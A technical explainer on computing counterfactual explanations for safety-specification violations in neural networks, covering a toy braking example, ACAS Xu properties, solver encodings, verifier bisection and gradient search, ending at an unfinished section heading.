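# Counterfactual explanations for safety violations in deep neural networks

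## What a safety violation is and what a counterfactual adds

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Engineers put such networks into systems that can hurt people, such as drones and cars, and write safety specifications that state what the network must output in which situations. A safety violation occurs when the network breaks a specification. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input or the situation under which the violation would not have occurred. For example, if a car fails to brake for an obstacle, the explanation might be that it would have braked with less glare on its camera. Developers want such explanations to find and repair faults, and investigators may want them after an accident. A counterfactual does not by itself establish whether the changed factor was a cause of the failure.

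### What a network computes

Take a toy network for that car. It has three inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1: the closing speed s, the distance d to the obstacle and the camera glare g. Its output is

y = 2·ReLU(s − d) − ReLU(g)

and the car brakes if y ≥ 0. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0. The multipliers (2 and −1 in front of the ReLUs, 1 and −1 on s and d inside the first) are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Real networks stack many such steps. In the notation of Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, a layer computes Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Vᵢ₋₁ holds the values from the layer before, Wᵢ the weights and Bᵢ some added constants, the biases.

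The gradient of the output is the list of its rates of change, one for each input. At s = 0.7, d = 0.3 and g = 0.9 it is (2, −2, −1), so the output rises by 0.02 if the closing speed goes up by 0.01, and falls by 0.01 if the glare goes up by 0.01. The gradient therefore shows whether to raise or lower each input to change the output in a given direction. The ReLUs make the gradient change abruptly at some points. Once the distance exceeds the closing speed, the first ReLU gives 0, and small changes to speed or distance no longer affect the output.

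### When a network violates a specification

A safety specification pairs a set of inputs X with a set of allowed outputs Y. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) writes such a property as φ = (X, Y). A network N satisfies the property if N(x) is in Y for every x in X, and violates it if N(x) is outside Y for at least one x in X.

For the toy car, suppose the specification requires braking whenever s ≥ 0.6 and d ≤ 0.4, whatever the glare. At (0.7, 0.3, 0.9) the network computes 2 × 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the car does not brake and violates the specification. This input will be the running example. Inside X the difference s − d is always at least 0.2, so the first ReLU passes it through unchanged and the network fails exactly where g > 2(s − d). This region fills about 5.6 percent of X, and none of it lies below a glare of 0.4. A team that tested the car only under overcast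 skies would never have seen the fault, however many miles it drove. This is why a specification covers a whole set of inputs rather than a list of test cases.

The usual real-world example in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its logic in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is worryingly large for certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used. Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the "intruder") in feet, the angle θ to the intruder and the intruder's heading ψ, both in radians and relative to the aircraft's own heading, and the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft in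 feet per second. The network returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties for these networks. In words, the third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In inequalities:

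if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores.

Their program, Reluplex, is a verifier, which tries either to prove that a network meets a specification or to find an input that violates the specification. It proved this property for all 42 networks they tried it on. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for the kind of networks common in image processing, cites the ACAS Xu work as a sign that the technique could work on real networks.

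The property rules out an absurd advisory, but it does not guarantee that the aircraft miss each other. At the speeds in the property, two aircraft closing head-on cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, while a strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees per second. Proving that they miss each other requires verifying the network together with the motion of the aircraft. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that at the time there was no proof that the networks prevent collision from every starting position. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) finds the combined system unsafe even under favourable assumptions: sensors without noise, an intruder that holds a straight course at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows each advisory at once.

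A network can also violate its specification without causing harm. The second of the ten properties concerns a distant and much slower intruder, and it requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score of the five advisories. Katz and colleagues reported violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but said the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues nevertheless used the same property as their main example of a fault in need of repair, and coloured the violating region as unsafe. Reluplex also found an input that violates the eighth property, which requires that, with a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the network advise either "clear of conflict" or another "weak left". This input confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had already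 revealed, and in this case the plan was to retrain the network.

A safety violation is a mismatch between a network's behavior and a written specification, and sometimes the specification is what needs fixing. A counterfactual explanation will be just as clear for a harmless violation as for a deadly one.

### Counterexample, counterfactual input, adversarial example

It is easy to mix up these three terms, partly because the same algorithms can produce all three things.

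A counterexample is an input, or a whole run of a system, that violates the specification, such as the failing input (0.7, 0.3, 0.9). Anyone can check it by feeding it to the network. The check is worth making because verification tools can be wrong. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) report in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* that a rounding bug had led Reluplex to return spurious counterexamples to the second ACAS Xu property for two networks that in fact satisfy it. A genuine counterexample proves that the network fails, but not which numbers in the input mattered. One can guess with three inputs, but not with a camera image containing perhaps a million numbers. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues complain that certification tools "are of no help in debugging unsafe DNNs".

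A counterfactual input is a changed version of the violating input on which the violation does not occur. Usually it must also stay close to the original. If the glare drops to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the toy network gives y = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the car brakes. So the statement "had the glare been 0.8 instead of 0.9, the car would have braked" is true of this network. This adds a contrast to the counterexample, because the engineer now has two situations that differ only in glare, and the car fails to brake in only one of them. The engineer can then start considering ways to reduce glare, such as a lens hood.

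Other counterfactuals are also true. At (0.75, 0.3, 0.9) the output is also 0, so the car would have braked had it been approaching the obstacle faster. This is not useful as safety advice, but it shows the engineer that glare makes the network fail at moderate closing speeds and not at the highest ones. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which set out this kind of explanation for automated decisions, notes that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, since it also matters whether a variable can change and how likely the change is in the real world. It recommends giving several counterfactuals, and warns against concluding that the variables a counterfactual keeps fixed are irrelevant. The glare counterfactual, for example, keeps the closing speed fixed, though closing speed also affects whether the car brakes.

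A change to the input can remove a violation without correcting the network's output, by moving the input outside X, where the specification does not apply. At (0.5, 0.3, 0.9), for example, the toy car still does not brake (y = −0.5), but there is no violation because the specification does not apply below a closing speed of 0.6. This change is nearly useless as an explanation of why the car failed to brake, so it makes sense to require that the changed input stay inside X and that the network's output be correct there.

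An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, non-random change to an image can arbitrarily change a network's prediction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such changes as small but intentionally worst-case, and adds that the network often gives its wrong answer with high confidence. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks identical to a human.

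The toy car has adversarial examples too. At (0.7, 0.3, 0.75) the output is 0.05 and the car brakes. If an attacker shines a weak light at the camera and raises the glare to 0.85, the output falls to −0.05 and the car does not brake. The altered input lies in X, so it is also a counterexample. But not every counterexample is an adversarial example. At (0.6, 0.4, 1) the output is −0.6, and the glare would have to drop from 1 to 0.4 before the car braked. A low sun is enough to cause this failure, without an attacker or a delicate adjustment.

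Searching for a counterfactual input for a safety violation is mathematically nearly the same as searching for an adversarial example, except that it starts from an input the network gets wrong and looks for one it gets right. Wachter and colleagues described the result of one method, which finds the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, as "a counterfactual by a different name". Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the terms are not interchangeable because they differ formally in their relation to the true label and in how close the new input must be to the original. Both differences also apply to safety violations, with the specification taking the place of the true label. An adversarial example must produce an error, whereas the network's output on the counterfactual input must satisfy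 the specification. The counterfactual can also differ considerably from the original and still be informative, while an adversarial example that differs visibly no longer serves its purpose.

The similarity of the searches can also mislead. Suppose the car's network took raw pixels, and a search returned an image with the same glare and added invisible noise that made the car brake. The image would meet the definition of a counterfactual input, but the engineer would learn nothing about glare from it. Wachter and colleagues recognized this problem early, writing that it is at least as important for the changed input to come from a possible world as for it to be close to the original. They also wrote that counterfactuals could not yet serve as reliable explanations for natural images.

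Some of the confusion is only about terminology. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues use "counter-example" both for adversarial inputs and for violations of any other specification, because the absence of adversarial examples near an input can itself be written as a specification. If X is a small box around the input and Y is the set of outputs that keep the desired label, the specification requires every input in X to produce an output in Y, and each adversarial example violates it. A violation may still not matter in practice. *DeepSafe* (2017) found adversarial examples in an ACAS Xu network, but experts on the system judged them to be border cases of little interest.

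### Where the subject comes from

Researchers were explaining counterexamples in hardware verification before they turned to neural networks. Hardware engineers use model checkers, programs that compare a model of a circuit with a formal specification. If the specification fails, the model checker prints a trace, which lists the value of each signal at each step of a run that goes wrong. *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality*, an IBM research report by Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2009), addresses the difficulty of finding where a long trace contradicts a complicated specification. In one of its examples, a transaction begins with a "start" signal and finishes with an "end" signal, a "status-valid" signal follows some time later, and no new transaction may begin before "status-valid" arrives. The method puts a red dot on a signal's value at a particular step if flipping that value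 would change whether the trace satisfies the specification, where necessary after changing some other values too. This counterfactual test comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation.

IBM built the dots into its model checker RuleBase, which applied them to every counterexample it produced. Finding the exact set of causes is computationally intractable in general, so the tool uses a fast approximation, which in one of the report's own examples puts a dot on a value that is not a cause. Beer and colleagues write that the dots make a failure substantially faster to understand. They base this claim on experience with the tool and give no timings, so it is reasonable but weakly supported.

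Wachter and colleagues started instead from European data protection law. In their standard example, a bank tells a customer, "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000", and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. They wanted explanations that a person could use to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without anyone having to look inside the algorithm. Their definition doesn't require knowledge of what causes what in the world. It also doesn't require a notion of a wrong decision, since the bank may have been right to refuse. The main change in safety applications is that a specification fixes in advance which outputs are acceptable. The explanation also goes to an engineer or investigator instead of the person affected by the decision.

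The University of Konstanz's *SCADNet* ("Structural Causal Analysis of Deep Neural Networks"), funded by the German research foundation DFG since 2023, combines the two lines. It plans to compute counterexamples for deep networks, elicit "counterfactual evidence for safety violations", propose automatic repairs, and finally fit all this into a general theory. The project description lists failure forensics in litigation among the uses of causal explanation. The obstacle it identifies is that a trained network has only its weights, whereas ordinary software has code whose logical structure an engineer can read. No one can interpret a red dot on the 212th node of the fourth layer the way a circuit's designer can interpret one on a signal called "start".

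In more recent work from the Konstanz group, Strobel, Azeem and Leue address the causal part. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* uses verification techniques to find causes, in Halpern's sense, of a network's prediction when its inputs depend on one another. The preliminary experiments use a single benchmark, a model of a security protocol with a network that predicts a risk score. Strobel, Azeem and Leue explain why that score falls above or below a threshold. The braking rule y ≥ 0 has the same form, but the toy car example includes no model of how its inputs depend on one another.

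## Computing the nearest compliant input with solvers and verifiers

A search for a counterfactual input starts from a failing input, which sometimes comes from an incident log or a test. Otherwise, engineers who don't need a proof that there are no other failures can find one with a falsifier, which runs the network on many inputs and steers the search towards a violation.

Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, tried this on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Their program turns the specification into a quantity to maximise or minimise. To violate the second ACAS Xu property, for example, it tries to raise the score of "clear of conflict". It draws 150 random inputs from the permitted set and runs the network on each. If none violates the property, it keeps the most promising inputs, narrows the input ranges to exclude the others, and draws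 again. The program found violations of this property in 43 of the 45 networks, the same number as an exhaustive verifier. On one network it took half a second, while two verifiers took 50 seconds and 6 seconds. The published timings cover only the cases in which more than 90 of 100 runs succeeded, and a run that finds no violation does not prove that none exists.

This step is easy for the toy car because failing inputs fill 5.6 percent of X, so 150 random draws would almost certainly include one. But a falsifier that stops at the first failing input it finds may return one barely inside the failing region, where a tiny change removes the violation and the engineer learns little from it. A search for the worst violation in X would instead end at the low-sun case, (0.6, 0.4, 1).

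### What counts as nearest

Call the failing input x₀. The task is then to

minimise dist(x, x₀) subject to x ∈ X, N(x) ∈ Y and x ∈ A,

where A contains the inputs that the engineer allows as alternatives. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, pose nearly the same problem for loan and bail decisions, with a favourable decision in place of compliance.

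At the running example x₀ = (0.7, 0.3, 0.9) the toy network gives y = −0.1. Both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged everywhere in X, so the car brakes as soon as 2Δs − 2Δd − Δg ≥ 0.1, where Δ marks the change in each input. The smallest change that achieves this depends on how one measures it:

| Distance | What it measures | Smallest sufficient change | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Sum of the changes | Raise s by 0.05, or lower d by 0.05 | 0.05 |
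| L2 | Straight-line distance | Raise s by 0.022, lower d by 0.022 and g by 0.011 | 0.033 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | Move every input by 0.02, to (0.72, 0.28, 0.88) | 0.02 |
| Any of these, if only glare may change | | Lower g from 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.1 |

The gradient is (2, −2, −1). The first three sizes are the shortfall of 0.1 divided by the gradient's largest entry (2), its length (3) and the sum of its entries' absolute values (5).

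Minimising L1 distance tends to change few inputs, so the answers can be described in a short sentence. If this is the main priority, L0 can be used instead. It counts the changed inputs, but it gives changes to speed, distance and glare the same score here because changing any one of them is enough. L∞ suits questions about sensor error, where every reading may be slightly off at once. The inputs within a given L∞ distance also form a box, the shape verifiers handle most easily. On an image, however, an L∞ answer is typically faint noise over every pixel. L2 does not favour any particular input, but its answers also tend to change every input a little, and the squares in its formula are harder for some solvers to handle. Mohammadi and colleagues tested two methods that could not produce counterfactuals under L2 on some of their datasets.

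The inputs' units matter as much as the distance formula. In ACAS Xu one input is a distance of up to 60,760 feet and another is an angle of at most π radians, so without rescaling, a turn to the opposite direction would count as a smaller change than four feet of distance. Mohammadi and colleagues divide each change by the input's range. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, suggest scaling factors such as the inverse of the input's standard deviation, so that a change counts for less in an input that varies a lot. If the engineer gives a change in glare less than half the weight of an equal change in speed or distance, the nearest compliant input to x₀ under L1 becomes the one with less glare. This weighting seems reasonable for a car that drives in and out of tunnels, but the engineer has to choose it from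 knowledge of roads because a solver can't.

The choice of A is at least as important. With all three inputs free, every answer in the table has the car approaching faster or the obstacle closer, which is no use as safety advice. An engineer considering a lens hood should let only glare change. One considering a lower speed limit should let only speed change, and only downwards. That second search has no solution, so no lower closing speed within X would have made this network brake. At a glare of 0.9 the car brakes only if s − d is at least 0.45, but here it is 0.4, and lowering the speed reduces it further.

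Inputs may also be linked, so changing one changes another. Kanamori and colleagues give an invented loan example in which one more hour of work per day raises income by 4 units and lowers a health score by 0.5. If an explanation lists one more hour, 4 more units of income and 3 more points of health, it overstates the effort needed to raise income, which rises with the extra work. It also understates the effort needed to improve health if the person takes up the extra work first. Kanamori and colleagues therefore choose the changes and their order together. They assume that all these links are linear and that someone has estimated them.

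Wachter and colleagues recommend generating several counterfactuals. Mohammadi and colleagues do this by repeating the search and requiring each new input to be at least a minimum distance from all earlier answers. Suppose the first L1 answer for the car raises the speed input by 0.05. If the next answer must be at least 0.1 away from the first, the search instead lowers the distance input by 0.05. Each extra requirement makes the next search slower.

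### Encoding the network for a solver

Because the toy network is linear throughout X, one can solve it by hand. In a larger network the ReLUs switch on and off as the inputs change, and an exact method has to keep track of every combination. Mixed-integer programming does this with linear inequalities and some variables that may only take whole values. Let z be the number that enters a ReLU and a the number that leaves it, and suppose that z always lies between two known bounds l and u. The encoding that Mohammadi and colleagues use adds a binary variable b, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

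a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·b, a ≤ z − l·(1 − b).

If b = 1, the last inequality becomes a ≤ z. Combined with a ≥ z, this gives a = z, and z must be non-negative because a ≥ 0. If b = 0, the third inequality and a ≥ 0 force a to be 0, so a ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. The inequalities therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, and b indicates whether it is on. For the car's first ReLU, s and d range from 0 to 1, so the bounds are −1 and 1, and the last two inequalities are a ≤ b and a ≤ s − d + 1 − b.

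The L1 distance contains absolute values, which aren't linear, so one adds a variable t for each input, requires t to be at least x − x₀ and at least x₀ − x, and minimises the sum of the t's. Some specifications also need several runs. For example, the second ACAS Xu property holds if the score of "clear of conflict" is below at least one of the other four scores, so one can solve four problems, each with a single inequality, and keep the nearest of the four answers.

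The solver uses a method called branch-and-bound. It first lets each binary variable b take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is an ordinary linear program, which is quick to solve, and its solution gives a lower bound on the distance to any compliant input. The solver then picks one variable, splits the problem into branches with b = 0 and b = 1, solves the relaxed version of each, and keeps splitting. Whenever it finds a compliant input, it discards all branches that cannot contain a nearer one. The search ends when the distance to the nearest compliant input found is within a small tolerance of the smallest distance still possible. Researchers also use branch-and-bound to look for causes.

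Its speed depends heavily on the bounds l and u. Where l is not negative, as for the car's first ReLU in X, the ReLU is always on and needs no binary variable. For deeper networks, the simplest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic, which goes layer by layer and assumes the worst case for every input to a neuron. These worst cases may be impossible to reach together. If two neurons both carry the value s and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −1 to 1. Mohammadi and colleagues get tighter bounds by replacing each ReLU with the looser linear constraints a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, then computing the largest and smallest possible value of every neuron. The bounds also tighten as the region around x₀ shrinks, which is a reason to search a small region first and enlarge it only if it contains no compliant input.

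The other classic encoding uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logic with arithmetic. Here each ReLU becomes a statement with two cases:

(a = z and z ≥ 0) or (a = 0 and z < 0).

An SMT solver takes these statements together with the specification and a maximum distance, and either returns an input that satisfies everything or proves that there is none. Reluplex is an SMT solver built for ReLUs. General-purpose SMT solvers do much worse, and Mohammadi and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that one might never finish on a network of 20 neurons. They reduced the slowdown by computing bounds first and removing the case distinction for every ReLU that is always on or always off.

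### Bisection with a verifier

An SMT solver checks whether a compliant input exists within one radius at a time. A verifier can do the same if given the reversed specification, which in the car example is that the car fails to brake on every permitted input within distance r of x₀. If the verifier proves this, there is no compliant input within r, and r is a certified lower bound on the distance to the nearest one. If it returns a counterexample, the car brakes on that input, so the nearest compliant input can't be further away than the counterexample.

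A search for the distance starts with a small radius, doubles it until the verifier returns a compliant input, and then repeatedly halves the remaining interval. Under L∞, the toy network's largest output within radius r is −0.1 + 5r. Starting at 0.006, the verifier proves that no input within 0.006 or 0.012 makes the car brake, then returns a braking input for 0.024. Halving gives a proof for 0.018, an input for 0.021 and a proof for 0.0195. After six calls, the distance is between 0.0195 and 0.021, and each further call halves that interval.

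This procedure is still useful when the verifier is slow. If the verifier had run out of time on the last two calls, we would still have the proof for 0.018 and the braking input for 0.024. The proof alone would refute a claim that the car failed to brake only because of a sensor error of one percent of the scale, since the car fails to brake even if all three readings shift by up to 0.018.

The upper end of the interval is more trustworthy because one run of the network confirms it, whereas the lower end depends on the verifier alone. The nearest compliant input lies exactly on the boundary (y = 0 for the car), so a rounding error or retraining can make it non-compliant. It is therefore common to require a small margin beyond the boundary.

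### How large a network exact methods can handle

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Finding the nearest compliant input is at least as hard, because anyone who knows its distance also knows whether a compliant input exists within any given radius. Each ReLU that may be on or off doubles the number of cases, so the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers rule out nearly all of these without checking them individually. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so experiments are needed to find out which networks solvers can handle in practice.

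Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, ran such experiments on networks with 64 neurons per layer, trained on four tables of data about credit, income and reoffending. For each query they looked for the nearest input that reverses the network's prediction. The exact method was the mixed-integer encoding combined with a search over the radius, with a limit of 60 seconds. DASH is their own fast method, which does not prove anything about distance. The figures are for L1:

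| Layers | Exact method returns a valid input | Exact method proves it nearest | Median time, exact | DASH returns a valid input | Median time, DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 2.0 s | 99.7% | 0.03 s |
| 4 | 81.0% | 46.8% | 60 s (limit) | 99.5% | 0.05 s |
| 8 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 60 s (limit) | 99.2% | 0.07 s |

At four layers, the solver found a valid input for about a third of the queries but couldn't prove in time that it was the nearest. At eight layers, searching outward from a small radius solved between 2 and 87 percent of the queries, depending on the dataset, while minimising the distance directly over the whole input range solved at most 2 percent on any dataset.

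Even a finished proof may not identify the nearest compliant input, because of solver tolerances and numerical errors. Pal and colleagues allowed the solver a tolerance and found valid inputs up to 0.0006 closer than the supposed optimum. Mohammadi and colleagues report that on larger networks, numerical errors in the solver sometimes made it return an explanation farther away than necessary, or none at all.

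ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so by this measure they are near the largest size a solver can handle in a minute. But they have only five inputs, which verifiers can exploit by splitting the input region into pieces. Camera networks are larger and have many more inputs.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, show how far exact reasoning currently scales for images. They address a different problem, in which the radius is fixed in advance. They look for a set of pixels such that, as long as these keep their values, no change to the other pixels within the radius can alter the network's label. The set is optimal if releasing any one of its pixels would allow the label to change. To find such a set, their program, FaVeX, goes through the pixels and checks them with a verifier, sometimes in groups. On images of handwritten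 digits, this took 21 seconds per image for a network of 20 ReLUs and 48 seconds for one of 100. It took 613 seconds for a network with about 25,000 ReLUs and 4,447 seconds (about 74 minutes) for one with about 230,000.

De Palma and colleagues could handle the two larger networks only by giving up optimality. The verifier kept exceeding its limit of 60 seconds per call. On the largest network, the ordinary procedure spent almost four hours per digit and found no images with a changed label. It put 452 of the 784 pixels into the explanation, too many to be informative. De Palma and colleagues therefore sort the pixels into three groups: those the verifier proves irrelevant, those for which it finds a change of label, and those it cannot decide. The undecided pixels stay free to vary in all later calls, which makes it easier for the verifier to find a changed label. It then found one for 207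 pixels on average, with 249 undecided.

In one of their small examples, a medical network with nine inputs, the verifier timed out on the seventh input. It proved the eighth irrelevant with the seventh held fixed, but found a change of label involving the eighth when the seventh could also vary. Both findings are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about the seventh input, and a report that only lists "important inputs" would hide that difference.

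These results are discouraging for computing the nearest compliant input. Bisection needs several verifier calls, and the calls at radii close to the true distance are the hardest. On a network with 230,000 ReLUs, bisection would probably leave a wide gap between the radius proved to contain no compliant input and the distance to the nearest one found. The results may even overstate how well the method works, because the large networks De Palma and colleagues used had been trained to resist small perturbations, which usually makes proofs easier.

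### Giving up the certificate

An engineer who needs a compliant input that is close, but not necessarily the closest, does not have to rule out every closer input. DASH keeps a list of up to 16 promising inputs that do not yet comply, starting with x₀ alone, and improves the list over at most ten rounds.

In each round, DASH first changes one input at a time. It uses the network's weights to compute a limit Lⱼ on how fast the output can change with input j, so closing a shortfall of Δ by changing that input alone takes a change of at least Δ/Lⱼ. For the toy car, the limits are 2, 2 and 1 and the shortfall is 0.1, so DASH would begin with steps of 0.05 in speed, 0.05 in distance and 0.1 in glare. Each step on its own lands exactly on the boundary. In deep networks the limits are much too high, which makes the steps too small, so DASH also tries multiples of up to 32 times each step.

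Next, DASH changes several inputs together. It computes the gradient at the promising points and steps to where the boundary would be if the network were linear there. It also steps from x₀ in the directions learned at these points, because a boundary point reached by a detour is often further from x₀ than necessary. The network evaluates all these candidates in batches, which accounts for much of the speed. DASH clips every candidate to the permitted changes before testing it, and finally moves the best one back towards x₀ for as long as it still complies.

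Across 9,000 queries on networks of 2 to 32 layers, DASH returned a valid input in 99.4 percent of cases, with a median time of 0.061 seconds. Its distance was within 5 percent of the best found by any of the ten fast methods compared in 94.6 percent of cases, against 41.1 percent for the next-best method. This measure is a little generous to DASH, because DASH itself often set the best distance and Pal and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods. On the 3,448 queries for which an exact solver had proved the optimum, a stricter test, DASH came within 1 percent of it in 82.7 percent of cases, though these are probably the easier queries.

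Unlike the exact solver, DASH does not guarantee that its answer is the nearest compliant input, or that no compliant input exists when it finds none. The lack of the second guarantee could matter more after an accident. In the same experiments, the exact solver proved for four combinations of network and starting input that no permitted change would reverse the prediction. DASH also found nothing in these cases, but its result alone could not show whether a compliant input existed.

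It is also unclear how well the results carry over to safety problems, because none of the tests involved a safety specification. DASH did best on tables that mix numbers with categories and restrict which entries may change. On images of handwritten digits, an older method for generating adversarial examples came within 5 percent of the best distance in at least 97 percent of cases under each of the three distances, while DASH did so in only 45 to 61 percent. For a controller that reads a handful of continuous sensors, it would be sensible to run both kinds of search and keep the nearer answer.

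### From single inputs to properties of a controller

*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) extends the search over radii to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, whose actions affect their later inputs. The engineer writes a property that can span several time steps and leaves one or more numbers in it open. The paper's tool, Reinfier, then searches for breakpoints, the values of those numbers at which the property switches between proved and violated.

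With one open number, Reinfier runs a verifier at both ends of the range and then bisects. When the verifier returns a violation, Reinfier jumps to the value where the violation occurs, which saves some verifier calls. With several open numbers, it steps through all but the last in fixed increments and bisects on the last. Yang and colleagues give the example of a network that should output more than 0 for every positive input. The breakpoint might show that the output is at first only guaranteed to be more than −5, and after further training more than −2, whereas a plain verifier would report "violated" both times.

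The number left open in a property can also be the size of a perturbation. In one sample property from Yang and colleagues, each part of the controller's observed state may shift by 0.01 or by 0.1, and the action may differ from the original by at most 0.2. If the size of the shift is left open, the breakpoint is the largest shift for which the property holds. To explain a violation, an engineer would instead write that the controller takes the wrong action in every state within a given distance of the failing one. The breakpoint is then the distance to the nearest state in which it acts correctly. Yang and colleagues use "counterfactual" for an input that makes a property fail, which is a counterexample in the sense used here.

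Reinfier can also perturb one input at a time, holding the others fixed, to find which one changes the output most. For the toy car, shifting speed or distance by 0.02 changes the output by 0.04, while the same shift in glare changes it by 0.02. An engineer relying on sensitivity alone would therefore examine glare last.

Bisection is safe for perturbation sizes because a larger region contains every violation in a smaller one, so the verdict can change only once as the size grows. It is not guaranteed to work for other unspecified parameters. For example, a controller might brake correctly at low and high speeds but fail in between, and a search that compared only the two ends would miss the failure. Reinfier also relies on existing verifiers for its proofs, so it inherits their size limits, and a property over ten time steps involves ten passes through the network. The engineer also has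 to describe how the state changes from one step to the next. One sample property requires only that each state variable rise by at most 0.5 after a positive action and fall by at most 0.5 otherwise. This loose rule allows runs that the real system could never produce, and the nearest compliant run may be one of them.

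## Searching for counterfactual images with gradients and generative models

One problem for exact solvers is the size of camera images. Even a small image of 128 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives a network 98,304 inputs, while an ACAS Xu network has five. Exact methods already struggled with digit images of 784 pixels.

Even an infinitely fast solver would not fix the other problem. An engineer can tell a solver to change only the toy car's glare, because glare is one of the car's inputs. In a photograph, glare or the lightness of a pedestrian's coat is a pattern across thousands of pixels, and nobody knows how to describe such patterns in the inequalities that a solver accepts.

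Engineers usually use gradients to search for counterfactual images. This only requires running the network and computing how its output changes with each pixel, which software for training networks can already do.

### Following the gradient

Wachter and colleagues look for the input x that minimises

λ·(N(x) − y*)² + d(x, x₀),

where y* is the desired output, d is a distance and λ is a weight. The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and the second penalises moving away from the original input. They solve the problem for one λ, raise λ and solve again, until the answer is close enough. The search can get stuck at a point where every small step makes the loss worse although a better answer lies elsewhere. To guard against this, they start from several random points and keep the best result. The others can serve as additional counterfactuals.

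For the toy car at x₀ = (0.7, 0.3, 0.9), the output is −0.1 and the target is 0. Let d be the squared straight-line distance and λ be 1. At the start the distance term has no gradient, so the gradient of the loss is

2 × (−0.1) × (2, −2, −1) = (−0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

A step of 0.05 times this gradient, in the opposite direction, leads to (0.72, 0.28, 0.89), where the output is −0.01, so the car almost brakes. The output term now contributes (−0.04, 0.04, 0.02) to the gradient and the distance term contributes (0.04, −0.04, −0.02). These cancel exactly, so the second step changes nothing and the search ends while the car still doesn't brake.

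This is why λ has to increase. With λ = 10 and smaller steps, the search ends at an output of about −0.001. No finite λ removes the shortfall entirely, so it is simpler to aim slightly past the boundary. With a target of 0.02 and λ = 1, the search ends at 0.008 and the car brakes. If the target stays at 0 and λ grows, the result approaches the nearest compliant input under L2, which a solver would find directly.

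Nothing in the loss keeps the counterfactual realistic. Wachter and colleagues show this on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The data code race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search instead returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Rescaling each input by its spread in the data brought the grade averages back into a normal range. A person can notice and fix these errors when there are only three inputs.

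With 98,304 inputs, the meaningless change is invisible. Suppose each number in the image runs from 0 to 1, and a braking network's output changes at a rate of 0.001 with each one. Turning one number all the way up then raises the output by only 0.001. But shifting every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the output adds 0.98, and 0.01 is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Lightening a 300-pixel coat by half the scale would raise the output by 0.45 at most. The coat is also the larger change under L2, at 15 compared with 3.1 for the noise spread across the image. A search for the smallest change will therefore return the noise.

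Jung, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks*, examined the network's scores for such results. They collected 100 failed counterfactuals from an earlier method, which the network classified as "0" although they still resembled the original digits. The network's raw scores for the digits 1 to 9 were generally higher on these images than on 100 real images that it classified as "0".

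Their remedy adds pixels to the change one at a time, choosing those with the largest gradient, and sets their values so that the scores resemble the average scores for real examples of the target digit. Comparing all the scores takes little computation and can be used to check any counterfactual image, but it can't prove that the image is realistic, because ten scores contain little information about 784 pixels.

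### Whether a counterfactual is an adversarial example

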